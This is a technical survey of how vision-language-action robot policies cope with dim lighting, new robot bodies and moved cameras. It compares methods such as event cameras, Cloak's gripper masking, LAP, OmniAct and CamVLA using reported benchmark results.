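Dimming white light seems to do less harm. In *HAF-VLA* (Gu, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid robot carried a box from a bed to a table and earned points for each stage completed. In dimmed light, the paper's own model fell from 86.7% to 83.3% and π0.5 fell from 70.0% to 60.0%. Moving the table by 30 cm lowered their scores by 13.3 and 30.0 percentage points respectively. Each score comes from ten runs, and a change of 3.3 percentage points probably means that one stage failed in one run, so the results can't show that one model handles dim light better than the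 other.

### Cameras for the dark

A conventional camera can compensate for darkness with a longer exposure, but moving objects then blur. A hand moving at 20 cm per second travels 2 mm during a 10-millisecond exposure and 2 cm during a 100-millisecond one. Brightening the picture afterwards helps only with detail that the camera has recorded. Zhai, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *E-VLA* that no later processing can recover parts of a scene that have become completely black.

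Event cameras work differently. Each pixel reports only when the logarithm of its brightness has changed by more than a set amount. Suppose that the edge of the ball moves past a pixel, so that the reflectance there changes from $R$ to $R'$ while the lamp stays the same. Then

$$\log(LR')-\log(LR)=\log R'-\log R$$

and the strength of the lamp, $L$, cancels out. In theory, the pixel reports the same change at noon and at dusk, although noise sets a limit in practice. The drawback is that a still camera in a still scene reports nothing, which makes the robot's moving wrist a good place to mount one.

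Zhai and colleagues tested the use of event-camera data on a small arm controlled by SmolVLA. At 20 lux, about 4% of the light on a typical office desk, the robot never succeeded at a pick-and-place task with ordinary images alone. It succeeded in 60% of attempts when the team drew recent events over each image, and in 90% when they added a small network to feed the events into the image encoder. Events helped much less with heavy blur. When images were blurred as if by a one-second exposure, adding events raised success on the same task from 0% to between 20% and 25%.

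*Event-VLA* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) routes events around the image encoder and the language model, and combines them with the language model's output just before computing the movement. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested the model in LIBERO at three levels of image degradation, with images made darker, noisier and slightly blurred.

| Simulated light | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | Event-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
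| Normal | 94.2% | 95.4% | 96.5% |
| Slightly dark | 91.7% | 93.9% | 96.1% |
| Dark | 89.3% | 91.6% | 96.5% |
| Very dark | 61.9% | 61.2% | 95.6% |

The conventional models lost only about four or five points at the second level, then about 30 more at the third. A robot that passes a test in moderately dim light may therefore fail in slightly dimmer light.

Without events, Event-VLA completed only 60.6% of the tasks in the darkest images. Adding events restored almost all of its performance, even though its language model still received those dark images. Darkness had therefore probably hidden detail needed for the movement, rather than disrupted the match between words and objects. The evidence is weak, however, because in most of LIBERO's suites a robot can work out the task without understanding the instruction.

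A simulated event camera probably also works better than a real one, because a program generates its events from video. On a real arm, Event-VLA's success rate was 72.5% in normal light, 70% in low light and 52.5% in near-darkness, compared with 75%, 55% and 15% for π0. Event-VLA still did much better than π0 in near-darkness, but its success rate fell 20 points from normal light, compared with only one point in simulation.

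Some of the benefit in these comparisons may come from the conventional camera's restricted settings. Zhai and colleagues normally fixed its exposure at 10 milliseconds and didn't let it amplify the signal in the dark. At 30 frames per second, the shutter could have stayed open about three times as long, so a well-adjusted conventional camera might have done better than 0% in the same room.

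## A different robot body

In most tests, a policy trained on an arm with a two-jaw gripper does much worse on a different arm or a five-fingered hand. This happens even though objects such as a carrot and a plate look the same as before, so the link between words and objects should still hold. Researchers disagree about the main reason for the drop.

### Three changes in one

A new robot body looks different in the image, must bend its joints differently to reach the same point, and can respond differently to the same command. Geometry almost completely solves the joint problem but helps less with the other two.

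Take a simple arm whose upper part has length $a$ and whose forearm has length $b$. To put its wrist at a distance $d$ from the shoulder, the elbow has to bend away from straight by an angle $\theta$, where

$$\cos\theta=\frac{d^2-a^2-b^2}{2ab}$$

If a robot's upper arm and forearm are each 30 cm long and the carrot is 40 cm from the shoulder, the elbow bends by 96° to reach it. An arm with a 40 cm upper arm and the same forearm needs a 112° bend. If it copies the first arm's 96° bend, its wrist ends up 47 cm from the shoulder, and the gripper closes 7 cm beyond the carrot.

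Forward kinematics calculates the gripper's position from the joint angles, and inverse kinematics calculates the angles from the position. A program can use both to translate between arms, first calculating where the old arm's gripper would have gone, then finding the angles that bring the new gripper there. This works only if the new arm can take that pose. In *OmniAct*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that approached an object from above with one arm but from the side with the Lite6, a smaller arm that had the object at the edge of its reach. Copying the first arm's grasp might have required a pose the Lite6 couldn't take.

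The same command can have different effects for mundane reasons. "Five centimetres along x" depends on which way x points, which varies between robots. The *HoloBrain-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that handles this by standardising joint axes, coordinate frames and gripper conventions. Motors differ too. Fan and colleagues list a joint stiffness of 3,500 for the Franka, a common research arm, and 30 for a light arm called the OpenYAM, so the two won't follow a command equally closely. A controller can compensate by finishing each movement before starting the next.

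Contact is harder to correct. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CEI*, converted demonstrations from a Franka with a two-jaw gripper to 16 other bodies, which combined four arms with three five-fingered hands and a three-fingered gripper. They covered each robot's finger pads with points $p_i$, each with a direction $n_i$ pointing straight out of the surface. For every moment of a demonstration, a program adjusts the new robot's joints to minimise

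$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\min_j\big(\lVert p_i-p'_j\rVert-\lambda\,n_i\cdot n'_j\big)$$

plus the same expression with the two robots swapped and a penalty for impossible joint angles. The new fingers ($p'_j$, $n'_j$) therefore touch the object in about the same places and from the same directions as the old ones.

The team then replayed the converted movements in simulation. A replay doesn't use a camera, so poor vision can't explain any failures. Averaged over the 16 bodies, the robots opened a drawer in 94% of attempts, picked up a cube in 59% and stacked one cube on another in 28%. The three-fingered gripper never exceeded 9% at stacking. Wu and colleagues attribute the decline across the three tasks to contact, because a small slip matters more when a task depends more on a firm grip.

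A change in the robot's appearance can make a policy fail even when the other two problems are small. *UniLatent* (2026) tested this with simple policies that received camera images but no instructions. Each learned one of three simulated tasks from 300 demonstrations with a Franka arm. The policies output gripper positions, which a controller translated for each arm, and the camera and scene stayed the same. The policies succeeded in 80% to 97% of attempts with the Franka, but in 0% to 5% with an xArm or a Sawyer, which also have seven joints and a two-jaw gripper.

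These policies were trained on only one robot, so a large VLA may lose less performance on a new one. They also took no instructions, so losing the link between words and objects can't have caused their failure.

### Hiding the gripper from its own camera

The problem is worst with a wrist camera, where the gripper fills a large part of every image and always appears in the same place. In *Cloak*, Piseno, Tevet and Liu (2026) therefore tried to remove the gripper from the policy's input images. They fine-tuned π0.5 on DROID, a dataset recorded on Franka arms that all carry the same black two-jaw gripper.

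The method begins by calculating the gripper's outline. The robot's description file contains the 3D shape of every part, and its sensors report the current joint angles, $q$. For a point $V$ on the surface of part $\ell$, the position in the image is

$$K\,T_{\text{cam}}(q)^{-1}\,T_{\ell}(q)\,V$$

Here $T_\ell(q)$ converts the point from the part's coordinates to the room's, $T_{\text{cam}}(q)^{-1}$ converts it from the room's coordinates to the camera's, and $K$ describes the lens. Doing this for all the parts and filling in the shape gives the outline, without needing an AI model to identify which pixels belong to the robot.

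The camera's position has to be accurate, though, and the positions recorded in DROID weren't, so Piseno and colleagues re-estimated them for each recording. The gripper is dark and hardly moves within the image, so they looked for pixels with both properties and shifted a simulated camera until the gripper's calculated outline covered those pixels as well as possible.

A policy trained with this outline could overfit to the shape of the hole. To prevent this, the program randomly adds one or two rounded bars to the edge of the outline and cuts one or two discs out of its interior during training. The discs would expose parts of the real gripper, so the program first covers the gripper with a shifted copy of the same image.

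The next step takes place inside the vision encoder, which divides the image into 256 patches. If more than half of a patch's pixels lie within the outline, the patch counts as gripper. In each layer of the encoder, patch $i$ collects information from patch $j$ with the weight

$$w_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}+A_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}+A_k}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ measures how relevant patch $j$ is to patch $i$. The program sets $A_j$ to $-\infty$ for gripper patches and to 0 for all others. Since $e^{-\infty}=0$, gripper patches pass nothing on. The same block applies in the language model, so neither the instruction nor the movement can draw on them. The image from the scene camera stays as it is.

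In use, the program calculates the new hand's outline in the same way, but without the random changes. It also translates between the two bodies, because the policy still receives and outputs joint angles for the original robot. Forward kinematics gives the positions and orientations of the original gripper's two tips, and inverse kinematics finds the arm position that puts the new hand's tips there. For a five-fingered hand, the team matched the tips to the thumb and middle finger. The policy's signal to open or close the gripper moves the hand between preset open and closed positions. The program runs the same translation in reverse to give the policy the robot's current position.

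### What the trials found

Piseno and colleagues ran 48 trials for each method on each robot, 12 for each of four tasks: putting an object in a container, taking one out, moving one next to another, and folding or unfolding a towel. The new bodies were the UMI gripper, which has a different colour, shape and width; the YAM, a different arm with its own gripper; and the Sharpa, a five-fingered hand.

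The experiments compared Cloak with two other policies. One was the same π0.5 policy without masking, which used the same translation between bodies as Cloak. The other was the policy that Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026), in *LAP*, had trained to describe movements in words.

The main measure was progress, the share of a task's stages that the robot completed. The table also gives the success rate, which counts only finished tasks. All figures are percentages.

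| Robot | Unmasked, progress | Unmasked, success | LAP, progress | LAP, success | Cloak, progress | Cloak, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original gripper | 89.3 | 77.1 | 87.9 | 75.0 | 88.0 | 75.0 |
| UMI gripper | 69.0 | 37.5 | 60.9 | 31.2 | 85.1 | 68.8 |
| YAM arm and gripper | 69.5 | 43.8 | 68.5 | 29.2 | 86.3 | 70.8 |
| Five-fingered hand | 54.4 | 16.7 | 60.2 | 31.2 | 81.8 | 62.5 |

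On the five-fingered hand, the unmasked policy's progress score fell from 89.3 to 54.4, LAP's from 87.9 to 60.2 and Cloak's only from 88.0 to 81.8. The difference was larger in success rate, which fell by 60.4 points for the unmasked policy and 12.5 for Cloak, so masking prevented about four fifths of the loss. These two policies differ only in the masking, so this is good evidence that the look of the hand caused most of the failures that remained after the geometric translation.

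The unmasked policy still mostly went to the right place. Its scores with the five-fingered hand imply that it reached the correct object, or the container holding it, in at least 35 of the 48 trials, though it completed only eight. In every towel trial with the UMI gripper, it reached and grasped the towel but didn't finish folding or unfolding it. An unfamiliar hand in the picture seems to disturb precise movement more than the choice of object.

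Leaving out the wrist camera, a simpler way to hide the hand, doesn't work because the wrist view contains information that the robot needs. A version trained with only the scene camera scored 36.5 for progress with the original gripper and 37.8 with the five-fingered hand. Cloak keeps the wrist view and removes only the part that shows the robot.

Randomly changing the outline raised progress on the five-fingered hand from 65.1 to 81.8. A version that added the new robots' real outlines during training reached only 72.1, despite this advance information about their bodies. Piseno and colleagues suggest that a wide range of shapes prepares a policy better than a few exact ones.

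The test was relatively easy for Cloak in some ways. All the tasks needed only two fingertips, so the five-fingered hand was used as a simple gripper, and the team doesn't claim that Cloak can handle tasks that need more fingers. They also designed the hand's camera mount so that its fingers appear in about the same part of the image as the original gripper. A mount in another position would have changed the camera view as well as the body. The comparison with LAP is the least certain part, because LAP's code for other grippers wasn't public and Piseno and colleagues had to write some of it themselves.

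### Repainting the robot

Cloak belongs to a line of work that began by editing the robot in the image. In 2024, Mirage cut the new robot out of each camera frame as the robot worked, filled the gap with background and drew the old robot in its place, so the policy always received images of the robot it had been trained on. Shadow, from the same year, covered the robot with a silhouette that combined the outlines of the old and new bodies, so developers had to know the new body before training. RoVi-Aug used an image generator to put other robots into the training images.

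*OXE-AugE* (Ji, Polavaram and colleagues, 2025) applied repainting on a much larger scale. Open X-Embodiment, the collection from which many VLAs learn, combines more than 60 datasets, but four robots account for over 85% of its real recordings. Ji and colleagues repainted 16 of the datasets with up to nine robots each, producing 4.4 million recordings. Their program removes the original robot from the video, fills in the background, simulates another robot following the same gripper path, and pastes the simulated robot into the video.

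Ji and colleagues trained policies in simulation on Franka demonstrations repainted with other arms, then tested them on an arm left out of training. Policies trained on three repainted robots did substantially better on the new arm than those trained on one, and often did about as well as policies trained on repainted images of the test robot itself. The three-robot policies also coped better with unfamiliar shadows and black rectangles in the image when controlling the original Franka. The researchers think that training on many robots teaches a policy to rely more on the gripper's position relative to the object and less on the arm's appearance.

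The researchers fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT and π0 on the repainted data and tested them on a real Franka arm with a modified gripper that had coloured pads. The models scored 75% and 82%, respectively. The paper reports these scores as success rates, but its appendix shows that they include partial credit. A robot that carried the carrot towards the plate in every trial but never put it down would score 80%. The robot body was also only partly new, because the repainted data includes both the Franka and a standard version of the gripper, though not together.

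Performance depends heavily on the quality of the repainting. When Ji and colleagues used RoVi-Aug's image generator instead of a simulator, performance fell by 27% to 30%, and some of the generated grippers were in the wrong place. The simulator avoids such errors, but it doesn't correctly show which parts of the robot an object hides. Repainting also assumes that every robot can do the task with the same movement, and the cube-stacking results in *CEI* make this doubtful for robot hands.

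### Making two robots look the same to the encoder

*UniLatent* leaves the images alone and changes the features. In a simulator, its developers put two robots' grippers in the same position, with the same camera and scene, and rendered one image of each. They made about 100,000 such pairs, with varied backgrounds and lighting, and 10,000 more with the objects from the test tasks. They then trained the old robot's encoder, $E_{\text{old}}$, to minimise

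$$\lVert E_{\text{old}}(o_{\text{old}})-E_{\text{new}}(o_{\text{new}})\rVert^2$$

where $o_{\text{old}}$ and $o_{\text{new}}$ are the two images of a pair. The new robot's encoder, $E_{\text{new}}$, is an ordinary DINOv2 model and stays frozen. A Franka picture and an xArm picture of the same situation therefore get nearly the same features. The policy learns from Franka demonstrations through $E_{\text{old}}$ and then controls the xArm through $E_{\text{new}}$.

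The averages below cover three simulated tasks on two new arms, with 100 attempts per task on each arm. On the original Franka arm, the policy with aligned features averaged 93%.

| Method | Average success on the new arms |
|---|---|
| Original policy, no visual correction | 1.5% |
| The same DINOv2 encoder for both robots, not aligned | 11.8% |
| Repainted images | 44.5% |
| Aligned features | 76.0% |

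Although DINOv2 was trained on general images, its features evidently still vary with the robot's body. The comparison between aligned features and repainting is unusually fair, because the developers produced the repainted images from the same aligned features. The gap was largest when the robot had to put a cup into a bowl. Repainting succeeded in 15% and 5% of attempts on the two arms, compared with 65% and 51% for aligned features. The repainted images contained errors around the wrist, the gripper opening and the objects, the parts that matter most for a grasp.

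On real robots, *UniLatent* needed ten demonstrations per task on the new arm, after which it succeeded in 27 of 30 attempts. RoVi-Aug succeeded in 23 with the same demonstrations, a difference that could be due to chance, and training on the new demonstrations alone led to 11 successes. Like Shadow, *UniLatent* requires its developers to know the new robot in advance. Cloak doesn't have this restriction, but it needs the new robot's description file when it starts work.

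### Labels for robots and words for movements

Another approach is to give the policy an input that identifies the body it controls. In *X-VLA*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave each data source its own learned tag, a small set of numbers trained along with the rest of the model.

However, a robot outside the training data has no such numbers, and the model can't work them out from a description. *X-VLA* averages 98.1% on LIBERO after fine-tuning, the highest of the 13 models in Zha and colleagues' comparison, but it completed no tasks on three robots outside its training data. It moved smoothly and sometimes approached the object, but never lined up the gripper well enough to grasp it. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) instead uses a written description of the arm, its control frequency and its command type, which a user can at least provide for a new robot.

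In LAP, Zha and colleagues changed the form of the movements the VLM learns from, and used no label for the body. A program converts each recorded movement into a sentence such as "move forward 5 cm", which describes what the gripper does rather than what the joints do. Half of the sentences give directions relative to the robot's base and half relative to the gripper. This resembles VLM2VLA, but the robot doesn't have to write out its movements, because a separate action module, trained alongside the VLM, produces them 25 times a second.

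The researchers tested LAP on a Franka with a new gripper and camera mount, a YAM arm and a Kinova arm, with 40 attempts on each. It had an average success rate of over 50%, with no training on these robots. They also trained a copy of π0.5's design on the same data, using compressed action tokens instead of LAP's sentences. LAP's success rate was about twice that of the best comparison model, a gain of roughly 30 percentage points. The π0.5 copy differed from LAP only in how it represented movements, so this is good evidence that the representation matters.

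All the publicly released VLAs in the test scored zero on the new robots, including π0.5 fine-tuned on DROID. Piseno and colleagues' unmasked policy, also π0.5 fine-tuned on DROID, completed 43.8% of its tasks on a YAM arm. The tasks were different, but the most likely explanation for the gap is that Piseno and colleagues converted the policy's joint angles for the new arm. A zero on a new robot can therefore mean that nobody converted the commands, so it shouldn't count as evidence that the model no longer recognises the carrot.

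Piseno and colleagues consider the robot's appearance decisive and point out that the grippers in LAP's tests all had two jaws and the same colour. Zha and colleagues give more weight to how the model represents actions. Each team changed one thing and found a large effect, so both are probably right about part of the problem. LAP's results on less familiar-looking bodies support Piseno and colleagues' view. LAP's success rate fell from 75.0% to 31.2% when only the Franka arm's gripper changed. In Fan and colleagues' tests, LAP succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts with a Franka and in none with an OpenYAM with an unusual thin-tipped gripper.

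*Cross-Hand Latent Representation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses one shared internal representation of movements for several robot hands, with a separate decoder for each hand. A hand can then do a task that only other hands had practised. But every hand in the test had its own decoder, so only the combination of hand and task was new. "Zero-shot" is therefore a weaker claim here than it is for Cloak or LAP.

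### Whether more training robots close the gap

If a policy fails on a new body because it was trained on too few, real robots don't offer enough variety to fix the problem. Open X-Embodiment includes only a few dozen types, and the released VLAs that scored zero in Zha and colleagues' tests had mostly trained on data from many robots. LAP drew 85% of its training samples from DROID, so its success can't be due to a balanced mixture of bodies.

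Simulation can supply far more robot bodies. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) trained walking policies on up to about 1,000 simulated bodies and found that policies trained on more bodies performed better on new ones. Fan and colleagues applied this approach to robot arms on a much larger scale. A program generated arms with six to eight joints and discarded nearly all of them because they collided with themselves or couldn't grasp anything. The final training set contains about 800,000 bodies and 1.03 million demonstrations.

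Fan and colleagues' policy, OmniAct, also receives a description of the robot's body, which gives each joint's position and axis of movement as seen from the camera. This lets the policy relate the arm to the objects in the picture. They tested it on 2,000 simulated tasks in which both the robot and the scene were new.

| Training | Success on new bodies |
|---|---|
| About 100,000 bodies | 36.2% |
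| About 400,000 bodies | 56.5% |
| About 800,000 bodies | 63.0% |
| About 800,000 bodies, no description of the body | 57.9% |

More bodies help, but the last doubling added only 6.5 points. The effect of the bodies alone may be smaller than the table suggests. Each body comes with one or two demonstrations, so the versions with fewer bodies also had fewer demonstrations and scenes.

π0.5, fine-tuned on DROID, completed 17.8% of the same tasks. It closed doors or drawers in 69.2% of attempts but picked up objects in only 1.9%, presumably because pushing something shut needs less precision. GPT-6 Astra, a general model rather than a robot policy, did much better than π0.5 with these unfamiliar arms. On the three kinds of task that Fan and colleagues gave it, it succeeded in 41.1% of attempts, compared with 64.7% for OmniAct, and in 54.8% when it had twice as many steps. It kept trying other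 solutions when one failed.

The same program generated the training and test bodies, so most test bodies have close relatives in training. Two real arms, neither of them in the training data, gave a harder test. The Franka resembles many of the generated arms, but the OpenYAM is lighter and shorter than almost all of them, and its gripper was also new to the model. In 20 attempts on each arm, OmniAct picked up and placed an object 14 times with the Franka and 13 times with the OpenYAM. The version without a description of the body succeeded 11 times with the Franka and never with the OpenYAM.

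This is the best evidence on whether training on more robots is enough. For an arm similar to those in training, training on 800,000 bodies provides most of the performance, and giving the policy a description of the arm adds little. For an arm at the edge of the training range, the policy succeeded 13 times when it received the arm's geometry and never without it. MolmoAct2, a model trained on real recordings from this type of arm with a different gripper, succeeded 7 times. Twenty attempts at one kind of task are too few for an exact comparison, but a difference of 13 to 0 is unlikely to be due to chance.

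Some robot bodies still differ too much for zero-shot use. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) trained a model on a single-armed robot and a two-armed one, then moved it to a humanoid. The earlier training gave the model a better start, but it still needed fine-tuning on demonstrations from the humanoid. OmniAct's invented robots are all single arms, and Fan and colleagues leave two-armed robots and humanoids for later work.

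## A camera in a different place

A new robot usually has its camera in a different position, though Piseno and colleagues designed their mount to avoid this. If the camera moves only a little, a carrot looks almost the same, so a model can often still recognise it. But the carrot now appears in a different part of the image, and a policy trained with one camera position may reach for the wrong place.

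### From the image to the workspace

Let $p$ be the carrot's position measured from the robot's base, and $(X,Y,Z)$ its position measured from the camera, with $X$ to the right, $Y$ down and $Z$ straight ahead. If the rotation $R$ describes how the camera is turned and $\tau$ where it stands, then

$$p=R\begin{pmatrix}X\\Y\\Z\end{pmatrix}+\tau,\qquad u=f\,\frac{X}{Z}+u_0,\qquad v=f\,\frac{Y}{Z}+v_0$$

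Here $(u,v)$ is the carrot's position in the image, $(u_0,v_0)$ is the image centre and $f$ is the focal length in pixels. To get from $(u,v)$ to $p$, a policy needs the carrot's distance as well as $R$ and $\tau$. If every demonstration used the same camera position, $R$ and $\tau$ never changed, and the policy could learn them as constants instead of learning to infer them from the image.

Suppose the carrot is 1 metre away in the centre of the image, and somebody turns the camera 10 degrees to the left on the spot. The carrot moves to the right, to where $X/Z=\tan 10^\circ\approx0.176$. In an image 224 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, that is a shift of 34 pixels, or about two and a half of the encoder's 14-pixel patches. During training, an object at that position and distance was 17.6 cm to the right of the centre line. The policy therefore reaches about 18 cm to the side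 of the carrot, even if it has identified the right patches.

Swinging the camera around the table while keeping it aimed at the carrot causes a different error. The carrot stays in the centre of the image, but the robot now has to move in a different direction in the workspace to move towards the image's right edge. After a 15-degree swing, a 20 cm movement in the old direction ends $2\times20\times\sin7.5^\circ\approx5.2$ cm from where it should.

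A policy could correct some of this by comparing the gripper and the carrot in each new image, but policies don't always do so. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *From Fixed to Free Cameras* that π0, trained with one camera position in the RLBench simulator, fell from 65.3% success to 6.3% when the camera rotated by 15 degrees. w2VLA fits the same pattern, since its performance dropped sharply when the camera moved in LIBERO-Plus, even though it received the object's true location.

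The loss is sometimes smaller. In *VersaCamVLA* (2026), π0.5 received four camera views, and its score fell from 48.9% to 30.1% when the cameras moved by 60 to 90 degrees. The extra views may explain only part of the smaller loss, because the models and tasks differ too.

### A good grasp of the wrong object

If the robot also has a wrist camera, moving the scene camera can cause errors that look more like poor grounding. In *CoRe-VLA*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) moved a real arm's scene camera by up to 1.6 metres, keeping it aimed at the centre of the table, and did not move the wrist camera. At each distance, they tested each model 30 times, covering five tasks, three camera positions and two object layouts. The middle columns show π0.5's results with the ordinary images.

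| Camera moved by | Success | Wrong object or step | Success with the old view restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 96.7% | 0% | 93.3% |
| 0.4 m | 66.7% | 20.0% | 93.3% |
| 0.8 m | 50.0% | 40.0% | 93.3% |
| 1.2 m | 23.3% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| 1.6 m | 13.3% | 76.7% | 83.3% |

At 1.6 metres, the robot handled an object competently but did the wrong thing in 23 of 30 attempts. For example, it grasped a tape measure while the basket's lid was still closed. It failed to complete any meaningful step in only three attempts. The wrist camera could still guide the grasp, but the robot needed the scene camera to see whether the lid was open or which object was closest to the basket.

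The last column shows that π0.5 had not lost the ability to do these tasks. Pan and colleagues kept the model unchanged and gave it a reconstruction of the old view. A depth camera measures the distance $Z$ at each pixel, so a program can reverse the projection:

$$X=\frac{(u-u_0)\,Z}{f},\qquad Y=\frac{(v-v_0)\,Z}{f}$$

It then converts these points to the old camera's coordinates, projects them into a new image and uses a small network to repair the colours and blur. Without the repair, success at 1.6 metres was 50.0% instead of 83.3%. The reconstruction restores both the objects' positions in the image and their familiar appearance, so the experiment can't show whether the change in position or the change in appearance had caused the policy's errors.

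This method needs accurate depth and the exact change in camera position, and it can't recover surfaces that the moved camera can't see. It also increases the time for each prediction from 244 to 478 milliseconds, although the arm can keep moving while the program computes.

### Acting in the camera's frame

Li and colleagues' model, CamVLA, estimates the camera's orientation from the image, so nobody has to measure it. It works in three steps:

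1. One part of the model predicts the gripper's movement in the camera's coordinates, for example "10 cm to the right in this view".
2. Another part estimates $R$ and $\tau$ from the same image. Roboticists call this pair the hand-eye matrix, although here it relates the camera to the robot's base, not its hand.
3. A fixed formula converts the movement to the robot's coordinates.

If the gripper moves from $c_0$ to $c_1$ in the camera's coordinates, its movement in the robot's coordinates is

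$$(Rc_1+\tau)-(Rc_0+\tau)=R\,(c_1-c_0)$$

The camera's position $\tau$ cancels out, so only errors in its orientation affect the conversion. If the estimated orientation is off by 9.4 degrees, a 10 cm movement ends at most 1.6 cm from where it should, and the robot can correct some of this error after the next image.

In simulation, the team trained on views 15 degrees apart, covering a half-circle around the robot, and tested on 24 angles in between. Each model attempted each of six tasks 50 times from every new angle. Adding CamVLA raised average success from 33.2% to 51.4% for π0 and from 28.4% to 38.4% for GR00T N1.7.

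The researchers trained on a real Franka arm with five camera positions, then rotated three of those cameras around the robot's base. Each figure below averages 300 attempts, 20 for each of the five tasks with each of the three cameras.

| Camera rotated by | π0 | π0 with CamVLA | GR00T N1.7 | GR00T N1.7 with CamVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 63.3% | 79.0% | 64.7% | 80.7% |
| 5° | 53.3% | 68.0% | 52.0% | 72.3% |
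| 10° | 39.3% | 55.3% | 35.7% | 53.0% |
| 15° | 16.0% | 29.3% | 14.7% | 33.0% |

CamVLA did better at every angle, but much of its lead existed before the cameras moved. Between 0 and 15 degrees, π0 lost 47 points without CamVLA and 50 with it. At 15 degrees, the estimated orientation was off by an average of 9.4 degrees. An estimate that ignored the rotation would have been off by about 15 degrees, so CamVLA, which is described as "calibration-free", detected only part of the change.

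Better orientation estimates alone wouldn't solve the problem. In simulation, replacing the estimate with the true orientation raised success only from 51.4% to 52.3%. When the training views were 45 degrees apart, success was 21.2% with the estimate and 26.3% with the true orientation. Li and colleagues conclude that most of the decline comes from how the scene looks from unfamiliar angles. The sparser training probably also included fewer demonstrations, since the team collected 100 per task from each view. Still, moving the camera seems to affect both what the model can extract from the image and how it converts that into movement.

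The image encoder also has to learn to represent the camera's orientation. When Li and colleagues did not use errors in the orientation estimate to update the encoder, the average error in simulation rose from 1.4 to 13.2 degrees and success fell to 42.6%.

### The same movement from every view

Another approach keeps movements in the robot's coordinates and trains the policy to output the same movement from different camera views. *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026) points out that this would fail with camera coordinates, because the correct numbers would change with the view. In a world-action model, the predicted camera frame also has to change with the view, even though the movement stays the same.

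Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, applied the idea to π0.5. They reset the simulator to a moment from a demonstration and rendered it twice, once from the usual camera position and once from another. They made 338,575 such pairs, and the correct movement is the same for both images in a pair.

At each step of refining random numbers into a movement, π0.5's action expert predicts a direction in which to change them. Let $v_0$ and $v_1$ be its predictions from the two views and $u$ the correct direction. Training minimises

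$$\tfrac12\big(\lVert v_0-u\rVert^2+\lVert v_1-u\rVert^2\big)+\lambda\lVert v_1-v_0\rVert^2$$

With $m$ for the average of the two predictions and $d$ for half their difference, this equals

$$\lVert m-u\rVert^2+(1+4\lambda)\lVert d\rVert^2$$

The extra term therefore increases the penalty for disagreement between the views, by a factor of about 2.8 with the team's settings, without adding a new target.

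In testing, each trained policy made 4,797 attempts with the moved cameras of LIBERO-Plus and 2,000 with the usual camera, all without the wrist camera.

| Training | Usual camera | Moved camera |
|---|---|---|
| One camera position | 91.1% | 16.8% |
| LIBERO-Plus's own images from moved cameras | 78.7% | 74.7% |
| Paired views, no extra term | 93.6% | 79.8% |
| Paired views with the extra term | 94.2% | 87.2% |
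| Extra term applied to mismatched pairs | 50.8% | 25.8% |

Most of the improvement came from the varied views, which added 63 points. The extra term added another 7.4. Performance collapsed when the term compared images from different moments, because it pushed the policy towards the same movement in situations that required different ones.

The training and test camera positions came from the same range. When the team left parts of that range out of training, the extra term still helped with unfamiliar camera distances, orientations and angles around the table. But training with the term did worse than training without it when the test camera was 15 degrees higher than usual and the raised training views were only 8 degrees higher.

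Three synchronised cameras recorded a real robot arm in 70 demonstrations of each of three tasks. The team then tested three new camera positions, with ten attempts per task at each position. With the extra term, successes rose from 48 to 67 out of 90 at the new positions and barely changed at the familiar ones (80 and 79). The hardest task was taking headphones off a stand, where successes rose from 5 to 14 out of 30. The thin headband was hard to see from some of the new positions, and agreement between views can't add information that is missing from the image.

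Huang and colleagues first tried to give the policy visual features that vary little with the camera position. The best-documented version succeeded in only 15.3% of attempts with a moved camera. The policy did about as well with features from the wrong image, so it was probably ignoring the added features and using its ordinary image features instead.

### A separate action for each camera

OVOA-VLA, which Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) introduced in *One View, One Action*, uses camera coordinates mainly for extra training. Its developers measure where each camera is and convert every demonstrated movement to that camera's coordinates. During training, each camera has its own action expert, which uses the camera's image to predict the movement in that camera's coordinates. A main expert uses all the images to predict the movement in the robot's coordinates.

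Each training step alternates between two ways of connecting the experts. In one, the camera experts receive information from the main expert, so their errors also help to train it. In the other, the main expert receives information from them. A small extra loss encourages the main expert's two predictions to agree. After training, developers can remove the camera experts and run the main expert alone at about the same speed as π0.5.

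On LIBERO-Plus tasks with moved cameras, the main expert alone scored 78.4%, compared with 75.4% for the full model and 66.2% for π0.5 trained on the same data. From new starting poses, the full model did better than the main expert alone, scoring 88.4% against 81.2%.

The team also converted the camera experts' movements using the camera's true orientation and had the robot carry them out directly. With the main expert informing the others, the scene-camera expert's success fell from 96.4% on the standard tasks to 50.2% with the camera moved, while the wrist-camera expert scored 70.0% with the camera moved. Using the camera's coordinates and knowing its orientation evidently isn't enough, probably because the scene camera never moved during training, whereas the wrist camera moved all the time.

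The team collected 50 demonstrations per task on a real Franka arm, using a wrist camera and a scene camera in one position. They then tested the models with the scene camera in two new positions, making five attempts at each of three tasks per position. π0.5 succeeded in 8 of 30 attempts (26.7%), and OVOA-VLA's main expert succeeded in 18 of 30 (60.0%). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but with so few attempts, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 57 percentage points.

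### Scores with and without a wrist camera

Li et al. and Huang et al. left out the wrist camera because a policy with an undisturbed wrist view could succeed without handling the moved scene camera any better. Pan et al. and Liu et al. kept the wrist camera because many real robots have one.

Including a wrist camera has a large effect on the scores. When π0.5 was trained with the scene camera in one position and tested on LIBERO-Plus's moved cameras, it scored 16.8% without a wrist camera. With a wrist camera, it scored 66.2% in Liu and colleagues' test, 72.0% in Pan and colleagues' and 75.4% in *Bridge-WA* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2026). Differences in training probably explain the variation among these three scores, but not the gap of about 50 points between them and the score without a wrist camera.

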